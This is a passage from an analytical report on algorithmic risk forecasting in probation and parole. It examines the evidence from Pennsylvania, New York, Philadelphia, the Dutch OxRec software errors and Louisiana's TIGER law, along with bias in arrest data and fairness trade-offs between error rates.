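The main contrary evidence comes from agencies that changed how officers used the time freed by smaller caseloads. Jalbert, Rhodes and colleagues (2011), in *A Multi-Site Evaluation of Reduced Probation Caseload Size*, suspected that earlier programmes had failed because officers with fewer clients worked as before or only watched people more closely. They therefore looked for agencies whose officers assessed each client's needs, directed people to treatment and concentrated on those at higher risk.

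In Polk County, Iowa, researchers compared people on either side of the risk-score cutoff for intensive supervision with a small caseload. Intensive supervision reduced reoffending by 26% for all offences and by 45% for property and violent offences. In Oklahoma City, smaller caseloads were followed by a significant fall in reoffending and a modest rise in revocations for broken rules. In four Colorado districts, where officers had not fully adopted the new methods, smaller caseloads made little or no difference.

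The pattern fits the explanation, but the evidence is weaker than a completed randomised trial would provide. The Oklahoma study began as a randomised trial, but this broke down when too many officers in the control group left. The researchers then compared changes over time between officers with and without reduced caseloads, which assumes that both groups' results would otherwise have moved in parallel. In Iowa, the p-value for all offences was .037, but Jalbert and colleagues had planned a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in only one direction. If they used that test, the usual two-tailed test would give about .07, which is not significant.

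Three places are also too few to separate the effects of the officers' methods from those of the other differences between Iowa, Oklahoma and Colorado. Jalbert and colleagues acknowledge that they had no comparison group for the methods themselves, because all the officers in an agency had received the same training.

"Swift, certain and fair" programmes, a popular way of enforcing supervision rules, respond to a failed drug test with an immediate, short and predictable punishment, such as a night or two in jail. Doleac and LaForest consider this the most promising approach to drug use under supervision, and in a randomised trial the original programme in Hawaii reduced later time behind bars. But when researchers randomly assigned more than 1,500 people in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas to the same model or to ordinary probation, they found no significant difference in arrests.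 An agency that copies a successful programme still has to test it with its own clients and staff.

### What better accuracy would add

None of these trials compared different methods of selecting people for lighter or heavier supervision. The first Philadelphia trial included only people forecast to be low-risk and randomly assigned how often they had to visit the office. It therefore measured the effect of fewer visits on these people. It does not show whether the department could have selected them as well without the forecast.

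The trial did not test lighter supervision on the 3,964 people in the same two regions whom the model did not rate as low risk. If the researchers had also assigned half of them to lighter supervision, they might have found a clear increase in crime, which would have shown that the forecast identified the people for whom lighter supervision was safe. If they had again found no difference, the department could have cut everyone's visits, or chosen whose visits to cut by age, by an old points scale or by lot.

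How much reoffending a forecast helps prevent depends on both its accuracy and the effect of supervision. Suppose an agency has 1,000 clients, of whom 100 will reoffend without close supervision, and can supervise 160 closely. Its new forecast would place 60 of those 100 in the closely supervised group, its old scale 50, and random selection 16. If close supervision stops 10% of the would-be reoffenders in that group, the new forecast leads to six fewer reoffenders, the old scale to five, and random selection to about two. Replacing the old scale therefore prevents one more client in 1,000 from reoffending.

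In general, the gain from a more accurate forecast is the number of additional would-be reoffenders it places under close supervision, multiplied by the share whom that supervision stops. If close supervision stops nobody, even a perfect forecast prevents no crime. If close supervision makes people more likely to reoffend, a more accurate forecast does more harm, because it places more of the people at greatest risk under such supervision. The confidence interval from the trial with high-risk men runs from a reduction of about 19% in the share charged to an increase of about 13%. Across that range, the new forecast in the example would result in between two fewer reoffenders and one more than the old scale.

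This also explains why no agency has directly compared two methods of allocation in a trial. A trial would need more than a million people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of one reoffender in 1,000. A more practical design would randomise only the people whom the two methods place at different levels, since everyone else gets the same supervision either way. If the methods disagreed about 80 clients in 1,000, a difference of one reoffender would be 1.25 percentage points among those 80, instead of 0.1 points in the whole caseload. Such a trial would still need many thousands of people, but several large departments could run it together.

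Philadelphia's two trials of visit frequency did not test how often officers should see people in the department's moderate class, the middle of its risk scale. One trial covered people forecast to commit no serious crime, and the other covered men forecast to commit a serious crime.

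## Forecasts in everyday use

In daily use, programmers must install the forecasting tool correctly, and officials must decide how binding its forecasts are. Tests on old records don't cover either step. The most detailed study of officials who began to receive machine-learning forecasts concerns Pennsylvania's parole board, which treated the forecasts as advice.

### Late forecasts in Pennsylvania

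In September 2008 Pennsylvania's governor called for a review of the state's prisons and parole board, after two people on parole had shot and killed two police officers. The National Institute of Justice then paid for machine-learning forecasts to help the board choose whom to release. Berk (2016) evaluated the result in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions*. He had helped develop the forecasts, so the evaluation was not independent.

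The model was a random forest with three classes: an arrest for a violent crime, an arrest for another crime, and no arrest. The board also saw a reliability rating for each forecast, based on how the trees had voted. A value above 0.5 counted as high, 0.4 to 0.5 as medium, and anything less as low. The rating measures how consistently the algorithm would make the same forecast for that person, but a board member could easily misread it as the chance that the forecast is right.

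The board phased in the forecasts between July and December 2012. Staff prepared one for nearly every case, but some were not ready by the person's parole interview. The delays seemed to have little to do with the person, so Berk could compare cases with and without a forecast at the interview almost as if they had been assigned at random.

To check whether the timing of forecasts resembled random assignment, Berk compared the backgrounds of people whose forecasts arrived in time with those of the others, across 35,842 cases. The two groups' average scores on the LSI-R questionnaire were 27.2 and 27.1, and the average age at first arrest was 20.1 in both. But 54% of the people whose forecasts arrived in time were in prison for a violent crime, compared with 34% of the others, because staff had given violent cases priority. Berk treats this as the only important imbalance and analyses violent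 and nonviolent cases separately. The group with forecasts also had fewer earlier convictions on average (3.8 against 5.3) and longer sentences (7.2 years against 6.4), so the groups only roughly resemble randomly assigned ones.

### The board's decisions

Berk focused on 14,283 people at their first hearing, held once a prisoner has served the minimum sentence. The board released 58% of people when it had their forecasts and 62% when the forecasts came too late. With so many cases, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but Berk considers it too small to matter. The larger share of violent cases in the group with forecasts may explain about half of it. Over all hearings, the board released 52% of people convicted of violent crimes and 62% of others, so having 20 percentage points more violent cases should lower a group's release rate by about two points.

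The next table gives the share of people the board released, for forecasts with a high reliability rating:

| Forecast | Nonviolent conviction, forecast late | Nonviolent conviction, forecast seen | Violent conviction, forecast late | Violent conviction, forecast seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 70% | 73% | 58% | 60% |
| Nonviolent arrest | 51% | 52% | 47% | 45% |
| Violent arrest | 54% | 39% | 40% | 41% |

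Even without the forecasts, the board was more likely to release people whom the model rated as safe. Berk attributes this to the board and the model using much the same information. The board already had the LSI-R score, a record of conduct in prison, and guidelines it had developed over more than thirty years. Berk also trained a random forest to predict the board's decisions, and it was right about 70% of the time whether or not the forecasts were among its predictors.

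The largest change in the table is for people with nonviolent convictions and a forecast of violence, whose release rate fell from 54% to 39%. Board members may have heeded forecasts of violence for people whose convictions gave no sign of it. But the paper does not give the size of this group or test the change statistically, and the pattern is uneven. Among people with violent convictions and a forecast of violence, the release rate hardly changed when the forecast's reliability was high, but fell from 61% to 43% when it was medium.

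### Did the board release different people?

The release rate can stay the same while the board releases different people. Berk could not observe how the board would have decided the same case both with and without a forecast, so he trained a random forest on the decisions made with forecasts and applied it to 5,153 people whose forecasts had come too late for the board to use. He projected that, with forecasts, the board would have refused 17% of the people it had released and released 48% of the people it had refused. Berk warns against taking these figures literally, but infers that the board might well have decided a substantial number of cases differently.

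Even that inference is doubtful. Given the 62% release rate, the two kinds of reversal add up to 29% of all cases. The model of the board's decisions was wrong about 30% of the time, so about this many apparent reversals would be expected even if the forecasts had changed nothing. Also, under the projection, the board would have released 70% of these people had it seen their forecasts, but it released only 58% of the people whose forecasts it did see.

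### Re-arrests after the forecasts arrived

For re-arrests, Berk used a longer period and a form of regression discontinuity. Researchers also tried this method in Philadelphia's low-risk trial, with a risk score as the cutoff, but Berk's cutoff in Pennsylvania was the date the forecasts were introduced. He followed 10,381 people released after a first hearing between February 2011 and the end of 2013, each for two years. If arrests had been changing gradually and then dropped suddenly at that date, the forecasts might be the reason.

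With three possible outcomes, the analysis needs two equations. The one for violent arrests is:

log(chance of a violent arrest ÷ chance of no arrest) = *a* + *b* × (1 if after the cutoff, 0 if before) + *c* × date

The term with *c* allows for a steady trend, and *b* measures the jump at the cutoff. Berk estimated *b* at −0.42, which multiplies the odds of a violent arrest by e^−0.42, or 0.66. For nonviolent arrests, *b* was −0.21 and the multiplier 0.81. Both results were statistically significant.

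These are odds relative to no arrest, which make the change look larger than percentages do. Just before the cutoff, the odds were about 0.05 for a violent arrest and 0.48 for a nonviolent one. In percentages, the estimated share of people released who had a violent arrest fell from 3.3% to 2.3%, and the share with a nonviolent arrest fell from 31% to 27%. That is about 10 fewer people with a violent arrest and 40 fewer with a nonviolent one for every 1,000 released, which would be a valuable gain if the forecasts caused it.

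Berk writes that re-arrests fell by roughly half as much as they would have if the board had followed the forecasts completely. Under that projection, the share of released people who were re-arrested would have fallen from 58% to 27%, a reduction of about half. The estimated share with any arrest fell from about 35% to 30%, a reduction of 14%, which is closer to a quarter of the projected reduction. Berk does not explain why the projection starts from an arrest rate of 58% when the later data start from about a third.

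### Can the board's decisions explain the drop?

Forecasts shown only to a parole board can reduce re-arrests mainly by changing whom it releases. At the new release rate, the board releases 580 of every 1,000 people it considers, and the estimated fall in arrests means about 29 fewer of those released are arrested. Berk's projected reversals would prevent far fewer arrests. Of the people the board would newly release, 37% had a forecast of no arrest, compared with 30% of those it would newly refuse. At those rates, exchanging 105 people, about as many as Berk projects the board would newly refuse, would add only seven people with a forecast of no arrest and so prevent seven arrests, even if every forecast were correct.

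Berk acknowledges that the fall in re-arrests may seem implausibly large given such small changes in decisions, but says he measured the decisions only while the board was getting used to the forecasts, and the re-arrests over a much longer period. The board may have relied on the forecasts more in 2013. The discussions about them may also have led members to read the files they already had more carefully, in which case the training explains part of the fall.

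The estimate also assumes that nothing else affecting arrests changed in late 2012. Berk knew of no such event, but notes that parole supervision and the practices of both agencies often changed. He tried four cutoff dates between 1 October 2012 and 1 January 2013, with similar results. The exact date therefore seems to matter little, but the results would also have been similar if some other change that autumn had affected arrests. He also assumed that arrests otherwise followed a straight-line trend. When he allowed the trend to curve, the estimates stayed about the same size but were no longer statistically significant.

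New York City's evidence on kiosk reporting is weaker still, because it shows only that arrests fell, with no comparison group of people who still saw an officer. Arrests may have fallen because of a change in policing or in whom the city counted as low risk, and the kiosks may have made no difference or even raised arrests slightly. The later randomised trial in Philadelphia is a better guide to the effect of fewer visits.

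### What New York's parole board could have done

Pennsylvania's board was free to ignore its forecasts, so its results do not show how much a board could gain by following them. Laqueur and Copus estimated this for New York State in *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions*. Using data on people paroled between 2012 and 2015, they combined several machine-learning methods to predict any arrest, and any arrest for a violent felony, within three years of release. They ranked prisoners by predicted risk and calculated what would have happened if the board had released those with the lowest risk first.

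By what the researchers call a conservative estimate, the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the rate of arrests or of violent felony arrests, while also removing racial disparities in release rates.

A hypothetical example shows how such a large gain is possible. Suppose 60 of 100 candidates have a 10% risk of arrest and the other 40 have a 40% risk. A board that ignores risk and releases 20 people will on average choose 12 from the first group and eight from the second, and can expect 4.4 arrests. If it released only people from the first group, it could release 44 for the same expected number of arrests.

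The gain looks even larger if the board holds constant the share of released people who are arrested. In the example, that share is 22%. If the board released all 100 candidates, the share would still be 22%, but arrests would rise from 4.4 to 22. If Laqueur and Copus's constant rate is a share of the people released, doubling releases roughly doubles arrests in the three years. Some of these arrests would have happened anyway, but later, because most prisoners leave prison when their sentences end.

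A board's refusals create a further difficulty, known as the selective labels problem. Researchers can observe how people behave on parole only if the board released them. For example, a board might refuse parole to a man with a good record because he threatened someone at his interview. A model that uses only the record will rate him as low risk, and researchers cannot check that rating because he was not released.

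Laqueur and Copus therefore tested their predictions on people the board had refused to parole and who left prison later, when their sentences expired. This is much better than assuming that refused prisoners resemble released ones with similar records. However, these people were older when they got out and had spent longer in prison, and either could change their risk.

### Philadelphia: the forecast chooses the division

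Philadelphia's probation department went further than Pennsylvania's board and organised itself around the forecast. According to Barnes and Hyatt, it has run a forecast for every incoming probation and parole case since 2009 and used the result to assign people to separate divisions for each level of risk. Officers in a division therefore work with people who have the same forecast, and the department can set caseloads and contact rules for the whole division.

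By the time Barnes and Hyatt wrote, the software had processed nearly 115,000 new cases, at almost 47,000 a year. If 15% of forecasts were high risk, as the department's leaders had planned, about 7,000 cases a year would get that forecast. At the error rates measured for Model C, between 4,400 and 5,600 of those cases would lead to no serious charge within two years. The number of people affected would be smaller, because some people have several cases.

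Once a department acts on its forecasts, the supervision it chooses may change the outcomes it uses to check them. Model C was largely unaffected because the newest cases used to build it began in 2007, and their two-year outcomes were nearly complete when the first live model started in March 2009. Models built on later cases are exposed to this problem.

The effect of supervision on new charges was too small to detect in the Philadelphia trials, but a department could further reduce the influence of supervision on its measure of forecast accuracy by giving ordinary supervision to a random sample from each division. If the sample included 500 people forecast as high risk and 21% of them later faced a serious charge, the margin of error for that rate would be less than four percentage points.

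### Swapped formulas in the Netherlands

A forecast that passes every test on old records can still be wrong in use if the software is faulty. This happened in the Netherlands, where three probation organisations share the OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism) tool. The Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) examined it in 2025 and published its findings in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*.

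OxRec uses 13 facts, such as age, sex and drug use, to estimate the chance that someone will reoffend within two years. It gives one percentage for any offence and another for violent offences, and places each in a low, medium or high category. Probation staff use it mainly when advising prosecutors and courts about a suspect or convicted person, for instance on whether to require treatment or ban them from a place. The court makes the decision. Staff also use OxRec during supervision. In 2023 and 2024 they used it about 43,500 times a year.

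Researchers at the University of Oxford developed the tool with data on people in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Before the Dutch service adopted it in 2018, the developers tested it on Dutch cases. Its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and it overestimated the risk of reoffending. The developers recalibrated it to Dutch rates by lowering everyone's estimate in the same way, but kept the Swedish weights for each fact.

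The definitions of 11 of the 13 facts had also changed. For example, having work meant at least four hours of paid work a month in the Swedish data, while Dutch staff also counted volunteering and looking after children as work.

The inspectors then read the program's code and found three errors, all present since 2018:

- The program applied the formula for prisoners to people who were not in prison, and the other way round. This made the estimates too high for people outside prison and too low for prisoners.
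- It treated anyone who had spent less than six months in custody as a non-prisoner. Because the formulas were swapped, this error happened to have no further effect on them.
- The weight for drug problems in the forecast of general reoffending was 0.512 instead of 0.571, so the risk for people with such problems came out too low.

The program also lacked two facts that the original model used. The Dutch service had left out migration background to avoid direct discrimination, so the developers gave everyone 30.75% of its weight, the share of the Swedish prisoners who had such a background. The program also treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so people with a psychosis got a lower estimate than the original model would have given them. The inspectors preferred retraining the model without the missing facts, because removing one changes the right weights for all the others.

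### How much the errors mattered

Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid ran a computer simulation of all possible combinations of answers, with and without the faults:

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

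If real clients resembled the simulated ones, about 9,000 assessments a year would have had the wrong category for general reoffending. This figure is uncertain because each simulated case is a combination of answers, and some combinations are far more common than others among real clients. The inspectors found that the estimates for general reoffending were too low in 75% of the simulated cases. The share among real clients depends on how many were in prison, because the swapped formulas raised the estimates for everyone else.

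In this table, "right" also means only that the category matched the one the intended formula would have given. Even that formula, with an AUC of 0.68, often ranks people wrongly.

Seena Fazel, one of OxRec's developers, told NL Times (2026) that the mistakes came from the local software and that the original developers had no part in it. The inspectors' account supports this. Fazel also rejected the statement that the tool "relies on" old Swedish data. The Dutch test adjusted the general level of the estimates, but the weights still come from the Swedish data.

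The Dutch test could not have revealed the swap, because it checked the model and not the program that staff would later use. The service could easily have found the swap by entering a few invented clients into the program and comparing the results with risks calculated by hand from the published formula. Comparing predicted with actual reoffending two years later, separately for prisoners and others, would probably have exposed it as well. The service did neither, and had no plan for regular checks.

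### Why staff did not notice

Dutch officers could depart from OxRec if they gave reasons, and the service described the tool as a mirror for their own judgement. Their final rating matched OxRec's in 78% of cases. They might have reached the same rating without it, so that figure alone does not show that they deferred to it. An earlier study by VU Amsterdam found that the OxRec score and the criminal record influenced the final rating most, and that the score was the strongest influence on ratings for violence.

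The procedure encouraged officers to agree with OxRec. The program automatically put the tool's percentage and category into the officer's report, then immediately prompted the officer for their own rating. Staff heard in a training podcast that their judgement without the tool was as reliable as tossing a coin. That was poor advice, since structured professional judgement has predicted about as well as calculated scores in other research.

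Officers also had little chance of spotting the errors. A typical general estimate was wrong by about five percentage points, and an officer cannot tell by looking at a client whether the risk is 34% or 39%. Human review is a poor way to find a small error that affects everybody, though it can catch an absurd result.

### The pause in 2026

The inspectorate warned the probation organisations in July 2025, and they corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. They stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, according to the government's response, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). Staff still assess risk with a structured questionnaire and safeguards such as review by a colleague. The government wants to bring OxRec back after a full check of the software and a closer look at two of its inputs,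 neighbourhood and income, which may lead to indirect discrimination. It expected to update parliament in the autumn. The tool's entry in the government's public Algorithm Register, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, gave its status as "In development" when last changed, on 16 February 2026.

Nobody knows how the errors affected people's sentences. An official quoted by DutchNews.nl (2026) could not rule out that some people had left jail too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely. The ministry says nobody can establish whether staff would have given different advice, because a human judgement can't be reconstructed afterwards. That is true of single cases, but it does not rule out an estimate across many cases. If the service kept the answers, it could recalculate every score and count the people who were put in the wrong category. It could also compare its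 advice on people just above and just below a category boundary to see how much the category itself changed the advice.

The organisations did not pause three other tools, which they use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectors found no errors in the code for these, but the program does not calculate the combined score that the manuals require when staff use more than one of the tools. The labels also differ from OxRec's. "High" on one of the three, the STATIC-99R, starts at a 19.6% risk, while on OxRec it starts at 30% for violence and 50% for any offence. Since the program shows only the label for the STATIC-99R, an officer could easily think that two men rated "high" on different tools were equally likely to reoffend.

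### Louisiana: a score that closes the door

Unlike Dutch officers, who could overrule OxRec, Louisiana's parole board cannot overrule the state's risk score, TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry). A 2024 law allows only prisoners whom TIGER rates as low risk to ask for parole. Seven national experts told ProPublica, which investigated the law with the local outlet Verite News, that no other state uses risk scores to exclude prisoners automatically. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have a moderate or high rating, though not all of them would otherwise qualify for parole. The board cancelled at least 70 hearings between 1 August and 13 December 2024 because of the score.

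Louisiana's corrections department and Louisiana State University developed the TIGER risk score about a decade ago to decide who should get counselling, therapy and job training in prison. The people most likely to reoffend were to get the most help. From 2018 the parole board also considered the score, as one factor among several. LSU says a low score was part of the reason Theortric Givens left Angola prison after 44 years.

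Before the new law, a high score led to extra classes, so overestimating someone's risk wasted some teaching time. Now the same error can make a prisoner lose the chance of parole. A cutoff that was sensible for assigning classes is not necessarily right for deciding who can be paroled, because the relative harms of overestimating and underestimating risk are completely different. If 40 of every 100 people rated moderate would reoffend, the law keeps all 100 in prison, including the 60 who would not reoffend, and for most of the other 40 it only delays release until the end of the sentence.

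The score mostly counts things that a prisoner cannot change, such as age at first arrest, work history and earlier parole revocations, and it leaves out efforts at rehabilitation in prison. ProPublica describes Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 who uses a wheelchair. The department rated him a moderate risk and told him two months before his hearing that he no longer qualified. The board had released Alonzo Allen, who had the same rating and a similar record, in 2021. Nearly four years later he was working full time as a truck driver and had not broken the terms of his parole. Two cases are too few to show how accurate TIGER is, but they illustrate the kind of fact, such as a disability, that a board could consider before the law and no longer can.

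The number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023, according to its own figures, although the bill's author argued that the bill would clear a backlog of unrealistic applications.

### What the fall in Louisiana's parole numbers means

ProPublica later reported that the board released 858 people in the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 and 185 in the two years after. The risk score is only part of the reason. Hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share that ended in release fell from 48% to 26%. At the earlier 48% rate, 714 hearings would have produced about 343 releases, so fewer hearings account for roughly three quarters of the drop and stricter decisions for the rest.

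TIGER's cutoff affects the number of hearings, but so does a rule that prisoners must now have a clean disciplinary record for three years instead of one. The board's director says an earlier law had also already released many of the people with nonviolent convictions. The stricter decisions reflect a new requirement for a unanimous vote and five new board members. The published totals do not show how much each of these causes contributed.

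ProPublica also reports that 40.3% of people released at the end of their sentence reoffended within five years, compared with 22.2% of those released on parole. This suggests that the board, working under rules that made TIGER one factor among several from 2018, was already separating higher-risk from lower-risk prisoners fairly well. It does not show that parole prevents crime, because the board had chosen the people it thought safest.

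The corrections department did not answer ProPublica's questions about how it uses the tool. The law has also made TIGER harder to check, because people with moderate or high scores are no longer paroled and the state cannot see how they would have behaved on parole. The state could still follow them after their sentences end, as Laqueur and Copus did in New York, but for someone in Alexander's position that means waiting another five years.

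## What arrest records can and cannot show

Louisiana can no longer observe how people with moderate or high scores would behave on parole. Other agencies have a milder form of the same problem because they don't observe offending itself, only records of arrests, charges, convictions and broken rules. Each record exists only because somebody noticed and recorded the conduct. The accuracy figures for Philadelphia, Ontario, Washington and Georgia all compare forecasts with such records, so a forecast counted as correct may still be wrong about what the person did.

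### Crimes that end without an arrest

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, measured how often a violent crime known to the police leads to an arrest. They used about 3.5 million incidents from 16 US states between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim whom the police had recorded as Black or white. The shares that led to an arrest were:

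| Crime | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

The true shares are probably lower, because these records leave out crimes that nobody reported.

The chance that an assault leads to an arrest depends heavily on location. In Memphis 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. If each city had 100 people on probation, and 30 of them each committed one simple assault that the police heard about, about eight would be arrested in Memphis and 16 in Nashville. A model built on both cities' records would rate the Nashville group as twice as risky, although both groups behaved identically. A forecast that flagged all 30 Memphis offenders and no one else would be counted as having 22 false alarms, because only eight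 of the 30 were arrested.

The same distortion can arise between neighbourhoods of one city, which is one objection to Philadelphia's use of zip codes. An agency cannot correct it simply by applying a fixed multiplier. Fogliato and colleagues found that the apparent effect of an offender's race on the chance of arrest changed in size, and sometimes in direction, with the mix of incidents they analysed. They conclude that the bias cannot be corrected using these police records alone.

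The main reply is that people who offend often are likely to be arrested eventually. If each robbery carries a 35% chance of arrest, someone who commits one will probably not be arrested, but someone who commits five has an 88% chance of at least one arrest (assuming the chances are independent). Arrest records are therefore better at identifying persistent offenders than at counting crimes. The reply is weakest for sexual offences, where Fogliato and colleagues warn that forecasts based on arrests may severely understate the risk.

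Undetected crime may also bias the comparison between forecasts and human judgement in favour of the models. A model built on arrests predicts who gets arrested, but an officer who correctly judges a client dangerous will be counted as wrong if the police never solve the client's crime. Nobody knows how much of the models' measured advantage comes from this, though officers seldom learn about undetected crimes either, so they have little chance to learn to predict them.

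### Which way the racial bias runs

In the table, violent crimes known to the police were more likely to end in an arrest when the offender was white than when the offender was Black. For these crimes, that is evidence against many critics' view that arrest records exaggerate offending by Black people.

Most of the gap comes from differences between places. Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders but 5% of those by white offenders, so the city's low arrest rate lowered the state's arrest rate for Black offenders. Within Tennessee's main cities, the racial gap averaged only four percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into investigating assaults on Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. They cannot tell from their data which explanation matters more.

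Drug and traffic offences are different, because police find many of them by looking for them. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that members of racial minorities run a higher risk of arrest for such offences. The direction of the bias therefore depends on what a tool predicts. Philadelphia's high-risk class covers only serious crimes, but to count as low-risk a person must have no new charge of any kind. A single drug arrest can therefore make a low-risk forecast wrong, even if police would not have made that arrest in another neighbourhood.

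### Closer supervision finds more violations

Suppose two clients use drugs equally often, so that any given test has a one in five chance of being positive. The first takes two tests a year and the second takes twelve. The chance of at least one positive result in a year is 36% for the first client and 93% for the second. If the second client had a high-risk forecast, the records will appear to confirm it.

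The Philadelphia trial with high-risk men shows roughly how large this effect is, because all the men had the same forecast and only their supervision differed. Intensive supervision more than doubled the share with a violation hearing but not the share with a new charge, so more than half of the hearings in that group resulted from the supervision.

A tool that predicts broken rules or revocations is therefore much more exposed to this problem than one that predicts new charges. The problem casts doubt on Wisconsin's early finding that most people whose supervision ended in revocation had been rated maximum risk. If officers followed the ratings, they saw those people six times as often as people rated minimum risk, and had far more chances to find a broken rule.

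Predicting charges only partly solves the problem, because supervision can also change the inputs to the next forecast. Philadelphia's Model C relied heavily on earlier jail stays, and intensive supervision led to more of them. A man forecast as high-risk in one case may therefore look riskier in his next case partly because of how the department supervised him. An agency could avoid this by leaving out jail stays that resulted only from breaking supervision rules, if its records give the reason for each stay.

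### Outcomes that nobody could observe

Suppose a judge sentences 200 people with identical records, sending the 100 who seem more dangerous to prison and putting the others on probation. Twenty of those on probation reoffend, and 60 of those in prison would have reoffended in the community. A model built on probation records will give everyone with this record a 20% risk, although the average risk for all 200 is 40%.

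This may do no harm in a probation department, because the forecast will be used on people whom judges have selected in the same way. It becomes dangerous if the state uses the model to decide whom to keep out of prison, since the people newly spared prison would reoffend at three times the forecast rate. The missing outcomes are therefore a more serious problem for forecasts used by judges and parole boards than for those used to set supervision. Researchers can recover some of these outcomes, as Laqueur and Copus did in New York by following people who left prison at the end of their sentences.

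Probation departments do have a related problem because they see each outcome only under the supervision the person received. For example, 40 of 100 clients might face a new charge under ordinary supervision but only 30 under close supervision. A department that supervises them closely and then rebuilds its model will estimate their risk at 30%. If it then moves them to ordinary supervision because of that estimate, 40 will face a new charge.

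This error is the opposite of the one caused by extra violations, because successful supervision makes a correct forecast look too high. Judging by the Philadelphia trial's confidence interval, a model rebuilt on the intensive group's outcomes would probably misstate the men's risk under ordinary probation by no more than about eight percentage points.

Time in custody also hides what people would have done if free, and it affected much of Philadelphia's high-risk caseload. Some of these people were in custody because of a new charge, which the department would count. But a man who spends 18 of the 24 months serving an older sentence has only six months to commit a crime in the city. If he does not, his high-risk forecast counts as a false alarm, though it may have been wrong only because he was locked up. A department could check this by measuring outcomes over a fixed amount of time out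 of custody.

### Models built for another time and place

Suppose 300 of an agency's 1,000 clients reoffended in the years used to build its model, 100 of them only by possessing cannabis. The state then legalises cannabis, and 200 reoffend. The old model still forecasts 300, which is 50% too many. The agency can correct the total by lowering everyone's predicted risk by a third, but people whose records consist mainly of cannabis offences will still rank too high.

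The Dutch version of OxRec has a uniform correction of this kind. According to Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, people in the Dutch test sample had more drug use and more violent offences than the Swedish prisoners, but reoffended less. This suggests that some of the facts the model uses predict reoffending differently in the Netherlands, and an equal reduction for everyone cannot fix that. The service could have retrained the model on outcomes collected since 2018, but did not.

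Its tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences have been checked even less. The STATIC-99R is based on data from 1957 to 2007, mostly from North America. In a Dutch test on men from 1995 to 2002, it had an AUC of 0.74, but the researchers did not examine whether its risk levels matched actual reoffending rates. The service's documents show no Dutch test of the other two tools.

An old model can still be useful. In the Chicago study of people born in different years, the fuller model greatly overstated the younger group's arrests but still ranked people almost as well as before. Such a model could still help an agency that closely supervises the riskiest 15% of its caseload, but not one that uses a fixed cutoff such as a 30% risk.

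Berk and colleagues, in their 2017 paper on fairness, recommend regular updates with the most recent data. They also point out that once an algorithm influences decisions, it may compromise the data for its successor. The newest cases are the best guide to current policing and law, but they are also the most affected by the agency's own forecasts. Supervising a random sample of clients in the ordinary way would avoid this problem.

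### Why equal reliability means unequal false alarms

Disputes about race usually start from error rates. *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants in Broward County, Florida, more often than white ones. Critics replied that a given COMPAS score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were correct, and an invented example shows why a score that is equally reliable for both groups must usually have unequal error rates.

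If 40% of flagged people and 10% of unflagged people reoffend in each of two groups an agency supervises, an officer can rely on the forecast equally for people in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend (base rate) | 250 (25%) | 160 (16%) |
| Flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Not flagged, but reoffend | 50 | 80 |
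| Not flagged, and do not reoffend | 450 | 720 |
| Flags that prove right | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 300 ÷ 750 = 40% | 120 ÷ 840 = 14% |
| Reoffenders missed | 50 ÷ 250 = 20% | 80 ÷ 160 = 50% |

Someone in group A who will not reoffend is almost three times as likely to get a flag as a similar person in group B.

No cutoff can avoid this if the forecasts stay equally reliable for both groups. If *f* is the share of a group that the agency flags, the group's base rate must equal 0.4*f* + 0.1(1 − *f*). A base rate of 25% requires *f* to be 0.5, and a base rate of 16% requires 0.2. The false positive rate is 0.6*f* ÷ (0.6*f* + 0.9(1 − *f*)), which rises with *f*, so the group with the higher base rate must also have the higher false positive rate. The exceptions are when the base rates are equal, which makes *f* the same for both groups, and when the forecasts are perfect, which means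 there are no false positives.

The agency could raise the risk threshold for flagging people in group A until the groups' false positive rates matched. It would then miss more of group A's reoffenders, and two people with the same risk could get different supervision because of their group. Berk and colleagues conclude that the choice between these kinds of fairness is political, not statistical.

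A badly chosen adjustment can also create a much wider gap in error rates than is mathematically unavoidable. In an example with real arraignment data, Berk and colleagues built separate random forests for Black and white defendants and tuned them so that forecasts of no violence were almost equally reliable (93% and 94% correct). The false positive rate was 24% for Black defendants and 2% for white defendants because the two forests balanced errors differently. The forest for Black defendants made about four false alarms for each missed case, while the forest for white defendants missed about three cases for each false alarm.

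### Black and white defendants at arraignment

Berk and Kuchibhotla (2021), in *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, tried to remove the disparity. They used data on pretrial release decisions for 300,000 people at arraignment in one urban area, with later arrest for a violent crime as the outcome. The results may not apply to probation or parole, where people have already been convicted and the decision is how closely to supervise them.

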